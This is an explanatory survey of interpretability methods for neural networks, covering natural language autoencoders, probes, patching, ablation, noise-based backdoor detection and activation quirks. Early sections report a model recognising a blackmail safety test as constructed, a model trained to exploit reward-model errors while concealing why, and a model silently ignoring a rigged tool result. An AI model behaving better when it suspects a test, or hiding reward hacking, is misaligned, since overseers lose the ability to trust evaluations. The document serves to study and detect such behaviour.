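Evaluation awareness is a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. Models sometimes mention this suspicion in their reasoning, but they may also have it without writing it down. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which the model could use for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

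To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each token. Another language model checked the descriptions for references to a test, and a response counted as "aware" if any of its 50 descriptions contained one.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model was aware it was being tested. They appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested. They appeared in less than 1% of real conversations.

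The 26% figure depends heavily on the counting rule and doesn't measure how sure the model was that it was being tested. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, about 26% of responses would contain at least one mention among 50 tokens, and about 45% would among 100. The comparison with real conversations is more informative because the researchers used the same rule for both.

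These results are a reason to doubt that a good score on a safety test will carry over to real use, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The effect on a SWE-bench score is less clear, because recognising a coding test isn't enough to solve its problems. But some descriptions named the benchmark, so it's worth checking whether the model has seen its problems or solutions before. Neither result shows that the score would have been different if the model hadn't recognised the test.

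Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected in three situations:

- It was generally higher on tests than in real use. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested.
- It rose when they steered the model's activations towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered away from it.
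- It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, although several of the differences could be chance.

Šekrst and Geld object that these checks don't establish a belief. A model might represent only that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, and this signal would change in the same way in all three situations. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than reading the model's own text did, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long.

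### Tracing a fault to its cause

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. This might lower a benchmark score slightly, but the score wouldn't identify the cause. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model began to answer, and often before any plausible clue in the prompt. For one prompt, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

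This made them suspect faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Such data could teach a model to guess a user's native language from weak clues and answer in it.

The NLA may not have been needed to come up with this idea. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. One model included the correct cause in its first three suggestions in all ten attempts, and the other did so in six of ten. The NLA's descriptions were still evidence for one explanation over the others, and the discovery of the faulty data supported that explanation.

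A model can also be at fault when its answer is correct. In another test, a rigged calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. This would count as a success in an accuracy score. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate analysis of the model's internal features supported this.

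### Finding a hidden motivation

Anthropic also tested NLAs in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The trained model had habits such as adding chocolate to recipes, and had learned to conceal the reason for them. An AI agent won the game if it discovered that the model knew its habits exploited such errors.

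Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases.

A recipe with chocolate can be good, so this model might get full marks on a benchmark. Even a test that caught the individual habits would not show that they had a common cause. The agents with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motivation. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer produced text about some of the habits but not about the reward model.

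### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. The description for the couplet, for instance, quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about specifics. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for names of people or things and 24% for other details.

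We can check claims about the prompt against its text, but we can't check claims about what the model believes this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur at several tokens, because repeated claims were more often true. They also test important findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt, searching the training data or steering the model.

Reconstruction error catches few false details. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took descriptions from an NLA for a Qwen model and made one specific claim false at a time. Reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of the claims. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, but masking its main words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests the error depends mostly on the description's general subject.

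*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this more drastically, by having Claude write false descriptions for the initial fine-tuning. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible, a far lower share than for Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6. Both NLAs usually quoted the last token correctly, which may be enough to rebuild much of the vector and could explain their FVE scores despite the implausible claims. The experiment used one small model and little training data, so larger NLAs may behave differently.

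According to Šekrst and Geld, the underlying problem is that identifying an activation is different from explaining it. A library shelf mark locates a book but doesn't describe its contents. Similarly, a description can contain enough information to rebuild a vector and still be wrong about what the vector does in the model.

### Tests with known answers

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions reveal information that a model can't give in its own answers. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text. The activations therefore contained information that the model didn't use when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was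 much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so giving the text to a stronger model is sometimes a good alternative.

As training continued, scores on the book-period test and on a mathematics test rose and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but when Bazzani and Mossing used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

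Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether activation-based tools help predict behaviour. In one example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the effects of hundreds of such edits from a transcript, with or without an SAE, an activation oracle or an NLA. None of the tools improved its predictions. The NLA's outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

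This is compatible with the success in the auditing game because the tasks are different. A model fine-tuned to have a secret may have activations about something absent from the prompt, and an investigator can notice that it doesn't belong. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, along with many other possible causes.

### Cost

The NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end GPUs. A trained NLA generates up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript could take 5 million generated tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer transcripts in full. A linear probe, by comparison, needs only one dot product per token.

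Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens reduces the number of descriptions, but Bazzani and Mossing found that it works better for some signals than for others. When a model invented a result for a clerical task, signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage, and averaging over part of the passage made them easier to find. A secret word appeared mainly at the start of the model's reply, and wider averages made it harder to recover.

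## How can one check that a recorded pattern causes the behaviour?

A probe can find information that a network does not use. Among the X-ray classifiers, network A uses the cloudiness of the lung, but a probe could read the metal marker perfectly from its third hidden unit, h3, which has no effect on the output.

An auditor can use recordings alone to check whether a probe's score reflects information in the activations or the probe's own learning. To check whether the network uses that information, the auditor has to change the activations and observe the output.

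### Checks on the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied the random-label comparison mentioned earlier to probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of the language model ELMo. Their control task randomly assigns each word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and keeps that label in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

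| Activations | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The neural-network probe was slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

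The last row is a baseline that keeps ELMo's trained vectors for single words but gives random weights to the layers that add context from surrounding words. The probe still reached 96.3% on this baseline, so its 96.6% on the trained second layer is little evidence by itself of what that layer learned. The selectivity scores suggest a real difference between the two, since the probe on the trained layer depended less on recognising individual words.

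Selectivity can be misleading because activations contain the identity of each word, which a probe can use to look up a random label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the information needed to describe the probe and the labels together, which penalises memorising.

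A control should also account for the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early activations work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

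Methods that don't use labels need an untrained baseline too. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on an automated labelling test of interpretability as those from trained transformers. A sensible label for a feature is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned the concept.

One can also test the probe on a different kind of data and train a classifier on the input text alone. If the text classifier does as well as the probe, the recordings may have added nothing, as with the hallucination benchmark, where a classifier could score 0.98 from the wording of the answers alone.

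### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers mainly use three interventions. Ablation removes part of an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activation vector. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the one recorded in another. Here is how each works on network A, whose output is h1 − h2:

| Intervention | Activations before | Activations after | Output |
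| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate h3 on scan 1 | (0.8, 0, 1) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.8 → 0.8 |
| Ablate h1 on scan 1 | (0.8, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 → 0 |
| Add (1, 0, 0) on scan 3 | (0, 0.6, 0) | (1, 0.6, 0) | −0.6 → 0.4 |
| Patch h1 from scan 1 into scan 3 | (0, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.6 → 0.2 |

Ablating h3 shows that the network ignores the marker, and the other three interventions show that h1 affects the diagnosis. But the last two interventions turn on h1 and h2 together, which no scan could do, because h1 is on only when cloudiness is above 0.5 and h2 only when it is below 0.5.

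### What does 75% restored mean?

In a typical patching experiment, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". The researcher measures the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run, and 0 in a corrupted run where the prompt names an invented landmark. The researcher repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation copied from the clean run, and the difference rises to 3. Then

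share restored = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (3 − 0) ÷ (4 − 0) = 75%.

This shows that the copied activation can move the answer most of the way to "Paris" in this setting. It doesn't show that the component does 75% of the work in a normal run. Two invented circuits, each with units a and b, give the same result for different reasons:

- In circuit 1, the score is 3a + 3b, up to a maximum of 4. Both units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one.
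- In circuit 2, the score is (4/3)·b + ReLU(a − b). Both units are 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one, and they are equal for every real input.

| Run | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 4 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with a patched | 3 | 3 |
| Clean, with a set to 0 | 3 | 4 |

In circuit 1, b is a backup route. Patching b alone would also restore 75%, so the two shares add up to 150%. Removing a from the clean run lowers the score by only a quarter. In circuit 2, a has no effect on any real input because a − b is always 0. Patching makes a and b differ, which activates a route that the network never uses on real inputs.

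Backup components can also hide a component that matters. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that some components of language models are normally inactive but take over when a researcher disables another. Ablation may then have little effect even though the disabled component was producing the behaviour. Running both tests, as in the table, helps to tell these cases apart.

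### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the properties that probes find most easily are the ones a model relies on most. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and removed one grammatical property at a time from its final activations:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every activation vector.
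3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Measure how often BERT still predicts the right word.

The repetition matters because a network can hold the same information in several directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly argues that ablating a single direction doesn't test whether a network needs the information.

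Removing many directions could damage any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94% in a test where the word to predict was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT without the property | BERT without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
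| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not worsen BERT's performance. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to BERT was only about 0.09.

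Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the number of directions removed varied too much to rank the properties fairly. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal did almost as much damage. After the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step, accuracy returned to at least 92% for the other five properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had also removed other information in that case.

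The result for phrases also applies only to the final layer. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted and removed phrase boundaries from earlier layers, the removal had the largest effect in the middle layers. BERT may use this information early and merely carry it to the final layer. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so a property that seems unimportant could remain in a form the probe can't find.

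### The dispute over patching a direction

Features often correspond to directions that involve many units, so researchers also patch single directions. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from run A into run B gives

new activation = activation in B + (v·activation in A − v·activation in B)·v.

Makelov and colleagues showed how this can mislead, using a network with one input and three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3. An input x produces the activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3, which equals x. All the information passes through h3, because h1 has no effect on the output and h2 is always 0.

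Now suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1, along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, (0.71, 0.71, 0). The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have transferred the input, although it left h3 unchanged. It picked up the difference between the runs from h1 but changed the output through h2.

To look for this effect in GPT-2, they gave the model unfinished sentences containing two names. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, and the model correctly fills in "Mary". They trained a direction to transfer information about which name came first, then patched along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. In the table, 0% means the patch had no effect and 100% means it removed the model's average preference for the right name.

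| What they patched | Feed-forward step in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, which suggests that the direction encodes the order of the names. In the feed-forward step, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole activation did not help. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing that step's weights with random numbers. They call such results an interpretability illusion.

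Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". In the three-unit network, they apply the same test to (0, 0, 1), the direction of h3, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct one. Patching along it also gives 5. But h2 can cancel part of this direction, so the test counts that part as one the output weights ignore. Without it, the patch gives only 1.8, and the correct direction fails the test. Wu and colleagues argue that activations from real inputs will usually overlap with directions that later weights ignore, and that this is normal in neural networks.

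They also doubt that the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 was a finding, because patching it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a single component that shifts the scores by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

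The reply shows that removing the ignored part is not a reliable test by itself, but it doesn't show that the feed-forward direction is a good explanation of GPT-2. The two groups largely agree on where the information is. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found the information in the residual stream after layer 8, with hardly any in the feed-forward step. The most useful safeguard is to patch the whole component as well, because this gives it an activation that the network really produces. If patching the whole component has no effect, a direction inside it probably doesn't explain the normal behaviour.

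### Predicting a fault and locating its cause

Mishra and colleagues, whose recordings on physics problems were described earlier, tested whether recorded patterns predict a behaviour and whether they also cause it. They wrote 155 families of four prompts, and the prompts within each family differ in one irrelevant detail. In one family, every prompt asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and mentions the floor area of the laboratory, which varies from 10 to 80 m² between prompts. They used a computer algebra system to check that these details could not affect the correct answers.

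Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer, 36 joules, for all four floor areas, so its accuracy did not change. But the probability it assigned to that answer was about 2.8 times lower with the largest area than with the smallest. The researchers called a family sensitive if the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65, which happened in half of the 140 families they labelled for Qwen.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.760, well above the 0.651 of a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. But a classifier based on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities reached 0.727, and with 135 families the gap between it and the probe could easily be chance. A probe trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly scored 0.766 on the same task, so the best probe's score may partly reflect how difficult the problem is.

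Tests on new data also gave weaker results than the overall score suggests. A fixed probe reached an AUROC of 0.820 on 15 families written after training, but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each of the two kinds of irrelevant detail they contained. The overall figure was higher because one kind had more of the sensitive families and also received higher scores from the probe. When the researchers held out whole areas of physics, the probe scored 0.750, which was not significantly better than the 0.734 of a shuffled-label control.

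To look for the cause, one study ablated attention heads on 20 strongly sensitive families and measured what fraction of the drop in confidence disappeared. A value of 1 means the whole drop disappeared, and a value above 1 means the model became more confident with the irrelevant detail than it was with the original prompt.

| Intervention | Share of the drop removed |
| --- | --- |
| Four heads in layer 16 | 1.870 |
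| Head 11 in layer 16 alone | 1.848 |
| Head 11 in layer 15 | 0.540 |
| Head 11 in layer 17 | −0.049 |
| Activations from a family that isn't sensitive | 0.590 |
| Heads in layer 10, as a control | 0.374 |
| Random changes of the same size in layer 16 | 0.021 |

Head 11 in layer 16 clearly influences the behaviour, and ablating the four heads did not lower accuracy on 40 other families. But the intervention usually turned the drop into a rise rather than removing it, so it doesn't reproduce the behaviour of a model that ignores the detail. It also worked on five new families with another kind of irrelevant detail, but had little effect on four of five families that restated a quantity in different units.

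The probe's direction had a much weaker effect. Adding it to the activations of 30 families that weren't sensitive made only 37% of them sensitive, even at twice the probe's own scale. The probe also worked best at layer 18, two layers after the heads that mattered, so the layer where a probe scores highest may not be where the behaviour originates.

The same method found no reliable cause in two other models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating several heads removed 1.748 of the drop on average, but the uncertainty range was −3.5 to 6.7. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figure was 0.086.

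### Random noise

Mishra and colleagues used random changes as a control, but a network's response to noise can also be informative. Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add random noise to the activations of an image classifier at every layer:

noisy activation = normal activation + σ × random number.

The constant σ sets the strength of the noise. They usually run each image 1,000 times with fresh noise and count how often the network predicts each class.

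With weak noise, the result depends on the image. The researchers define an image's escape noise as the lowest σ at which the network gives its original answer in at most half of the runs. Typical images withstood more noise than unusual ones that the network had probably memorised. Average escape noise also fell as the researchers gave more of the training images random labels. This trend did not appear consistently when they added noise to the input images or the weights.

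Strong enough noise makes the image irrelevant to the prediction. Suppose the image puts one class ahead of another by 5 points, and in one run the noise favours the second class by 0.3σ, where σ is the noise strength. At σ = 1, the noise adds only 0.3 points to the second class and the network still predicts the first, but at σ = 100 it adds 30 points and the network predicts the second. Ren and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks the image's contribution stays limited however strong the noise becomes, so the predictions eventually depend only on the network and the type of noise.

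In normal networks, these predictions were spread over many classes, but in networks with a backdoor, almost all of them fell on the class the attacker had chosen. This held for five kinds of attack on three combinations of network and dataset. The test needs no example of the trigger. The difference was less clear in a vision transformer, where the predictions first gathered on the attacker's class and then partly spread out again as the noise increased.

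Strong noise produces activations far outside the range that real images produce. The concentration on one class is therefore only a warning sign of a possible backdoor, and it doesn't identify the trigger or the units that respond to it. Finding those requires targeted interventions on images that contain the trigger.

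## How does the architecture limit what a recording shows?

The noise test for backdoors gave clearer results in convolutional networks than in a vision transformer. Many analyses depend on the architecture because it determines which activations exist, how large they normally are, and where the network keeps information from one step to the next.

### Convolutional networks

Averaging a channel's activations over all positions saves space but discards how they were distributed across the image. Suppose a channel of 28 by 28 positions detects a metal marker on an X-ray. On a scan with a marker, its activation is 8 at four positions and 0 at the other 780, so the mean is 32 ÷ 784, or about 0.04. A scan with faint grain everywhere could have an activation of about 0.04 at every position, giving the same mean. The maximum distinguishes the two scans, but it is 8 whether the marker is in a corner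 or over the lung.

Averages also hide which features occur at the same position. If one channel detects red and another detects round shapes, a red ball beside a green box can give the same two averages as a green ball beside a red box, even though only the red ball activates both channels at the same position.

One way to keep this information is to treat every position as a separate vector. *CASL* (2026) does this with an image generator. It splits a map of height H, width W and C channels into H × W vectors of C numbers each, then trains a sparse autoencoder on them. A 28 × 28 map gives 784 vectors per image, but neighbouring vectors are far from independent because they describe overlapping parts of the image. A probe's training and test data should therefore come from different images, not just different positions.

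Averaging a recording over positions loses no information that later layers use if the network does the same averaging at that point. ResNet-50 averages each channel over all positions just before its last layer, so the averaged vector contains everything the last layer receives.

### When is a unit inactive?

Counting zeros is enough to find inactive ReLU units, but other activation functions need a different test. The table shows what several common functions do to the same weighted sum.

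| Weighted sum | ReLU | Leaky ReLU (slope 0.1) | GELU | Swish | tanh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.000001 | −0.03 | −0.9999 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.16 | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

A GELU unit whose summed input is always −5 contributes almost nothing, but counting exact zeros would not detect it. Counting zeros would be even more misleading for tanh, because a unit with output 0 responds strongly to small changes in its input, while one stuck at −0.9999 hardly responds.

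*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2025) counts a unit as dead if it is stuck where its activation function is nearly flat, or if its output is negligible compared with the rest of the layer. In the paper's saturation tests, "nearly flat" means a slope below 0.001. A tanh unit reaches this when its weighted sum is above about 4.1 or below about −4.1.

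In one study, researchers trained the same small image classifier with 11 activation functions. When it learned all 100 classes together, accuracy was between 71.4% and 73.7% for every function except tanh and sigmoid, which did worse. When the classes arrived in groups, accuracy with the same nine functions ranged from 20.9% to 33.0%. GELU avoids the exact zeros that ReLU outputs, but it had the lowest accuracy of the nine, so avoiding exact zeros is not enough to keep a network learning. The share of dead units had a correlation of −0.51 with accuracy, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

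Many recent language models use SwiGLU, in which each unit calculates two weighted sums, g and u, of the same inputs and outputs Swish(g) × u. The product can be near 0 because g is strongly negative or because u is close to 0, and telling these cases apart requires recording both factors. The output can also be strongly negative (about −11.4 when g = 3 and u = −4), so a search for the inputs with the highest activations would miss inputs that the unit responds to strongly.

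### Massive activations and attention sinks

A transformer has one residual stream vector per token and layer, all with the same number of entries, which makes recordings easy to compare. But a few entries in these vectors can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues defined an activation as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median in the same vector.

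Massive activations often occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The attention weights of a head must add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. In that case, the weight often goes to the first token, which every later token can attend to.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the two are connected in Llama and Qwen models:

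1. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention step applies the same fixed linear calculation to it in every text. This turns its vector towards a particular direction.
2. One or two early layers strongly amplify vectors that point in this direction. They add huge values, often in the thousands, to a few entries.
3. These values stay in the stream until one of the last layers adds matching values with the opposite sign.
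4. In between, each layer rescales its input to a standard length. The huge entries take up almost all of this length, so the rest shrink to nearly 0. Tokens with massive activations then look almost identical to the attention heads, which can use them as a default target.

More than 98% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary developed massive activations when they came first in a text. Full stops and line breaks sometimes develop them later in a text. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the massive activations in Qwen3-4B appear at layer 7. From that layer through the middle layers, the first token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction, whichever token it is.

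Attention sinks can occur without huge activations. Sun and colleagues trained language models with 7 billion parameters and added a second rescaling step to each block's output. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of attention sinks hardly changed (46.0% to 44.7%). A recording without huge values therefore doesn't rule out sinks, and checking for them requires the attention patterns.

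### How one huge entry distorts a comparison

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Take the vectors

a = (300, 2, 1, 2) and b = (300, 1, 2, −2).

Their dot product is 90,000 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 90,000, and each has a squared length of 90,009. The cosine similarity is 90,000 ÷ 90,009 = 0.9999, so the vectors look nearly identical. Without the first entry, the dot product is 0 and the vectors are unrelated.

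A single large entry distorts other summaries in the same way. The average absolute value in a is 76, although three of its four entries are no larger than 2. Such an entry also mostly determines a vector's length and the first direction that a method like singular value decomposition finds.

When activations are averaged over tokens, a large value at the first token can make the average depend on the text's length. If an entry in the activation vector is 300 at the first token and 0 at all the others, its mean is 30 in a text of 10 tokens and 3 in a text of 100. A probe on the averaged vectors could then use this entry to estimate the text's length, and so appear to detect any property that long texts tend to have.

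Leaving out the first token helps, as does repeating each comparison without the largest entries. Another option is to standardise each entry by subtracting its mean across inputs and dividing by its standard deviation. This works badly if the recording mixes first tokens with later ones, because the first tokens then determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

### Measurements across open models

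The size of the problem depends heavily on the model. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts and recorded the largest activation anywhere in each model (*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*). Some models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights, and others were mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Type | Largest activation |
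| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 132 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1,512 |
| Ling-mini, after 20 trillion tokens | Mixture of experts | 10,240 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dense | 13,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 35,328 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Dense | 696,320 |

Larger models in the same family usually had larger activation maxima, but the differences between families were much greater. In 22 of the 24 models, the maximum was in the residual stream. Two mixture-of-experts models had maxima 14 and 23 times lower than dense models of similar size from the same family. These two comparisons are weak evidence that mixture-of-experts models generally have lower maxima, and GPT-OSS-20B, another mixture-of-experts model, reached at least 43,000.

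Chen and colleagues count 20 of the 24 models as having massive activations under the two-part definition. That may be slightly too many, since the 20 include Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, whose listed values are only about 59 and 742 times the median. Qwen2.5-1.5B does not meet the definition because its maximum of 7,968 is only about 570 times the median, but an entry of that size can still distort a comparison.

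An analyst also can't reuse a list of affected entries from another model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seeds, and no two versions shared any of their three largest entries. Within a single training run, the affected entries settled early. In a smaller model, they were the same for ten unrelated texts, so identifying them once per model may be enough.

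McClendon and colleagues also warn that the maximum and its ratio to the median can move in opposite directions during training. If the maximum falls from 300 to 240 while the median falls from 1 to 0.5, the ratio rises from 300 to 480. A log should therefore include both the maximum and the ratio.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, experts that the router doesn't choose for a token produce no activations for it, so their values are missing rather than zero. Suppose a unit's activation averages 2 when its expert runs, but the router chooses that expert for only 1% of tokens. Filling in zeros for the other tokens lowers the unit's average to 0.02, and a dormancy score could then wrongly classify it as nearly silent.

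Rarely used experts also produce few activations to record. If the router picks an expert for 1 token in 10,000, a million tokens give only 100 vectors, too few for a reliable probe. These vectors don't come from a random sample of text either, because the router selects the tokens. In a case study from *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025), the router sent "December" to an expert that mostly handles the names of months. A unit in that expert might respond to something much broader than months, but a recording of ordinary text could hardly show this because the expert receives few other tokens.

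Each record should therefore include the experts chosen for the token in every layer and their routing weights. *MixtureKit* (2025) displays these and uses them to find experts that are underused, or a single expert that receives most of the tokens. In one of its designs, the different parts of a feed-forward step have separate routers, so each layer needs more than one entry.

The work on delayed generalisation showed that routes are informative on their own, but they are easy to overinterpret. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that no single concept describes what an expert does, so it explains each expert with several sparse autoencoder features that predict when the router will choose it. A label based only on an expert's most common tokens can miss most of this.

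Routing can also complicate comparisons between two runs. If two experts have almost the same routing score, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, and the token's activations then come from different weights. Recording the residual stream avoids the problem of missing activations, because every token has a vector there regardless of which experts processed it.

### Recurrent and state-space models

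A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and carries information forward in a state of fixed size. State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks that can be trained efficiently on long texts. In simplified form, each number in Mamba's state changes with every token according to

new state = exp(−Δ·a) × old state + Δ·b × input.

Training fixes a, but the network recalculates Δ and b for each token. If a = 1, a Δ of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, while a Δ of 3 keeps 5%. The state at the last token is therefore a compressed record of the whole text.

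A hook can also copy Mamba's residual stream, but the recurrent state is harder to record. *Mamba* (2023) describes a fast program that calculates the states in the GPU's small on-chip memory and writes only the layer's outputs to main memory, so a hook on the layer can't copy the states. *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression* (2026) instead records the inputs to the recurrence and repeats the calculation. The rebuilt states differed from those in a slower reference program by at most about 2 parts in a million.

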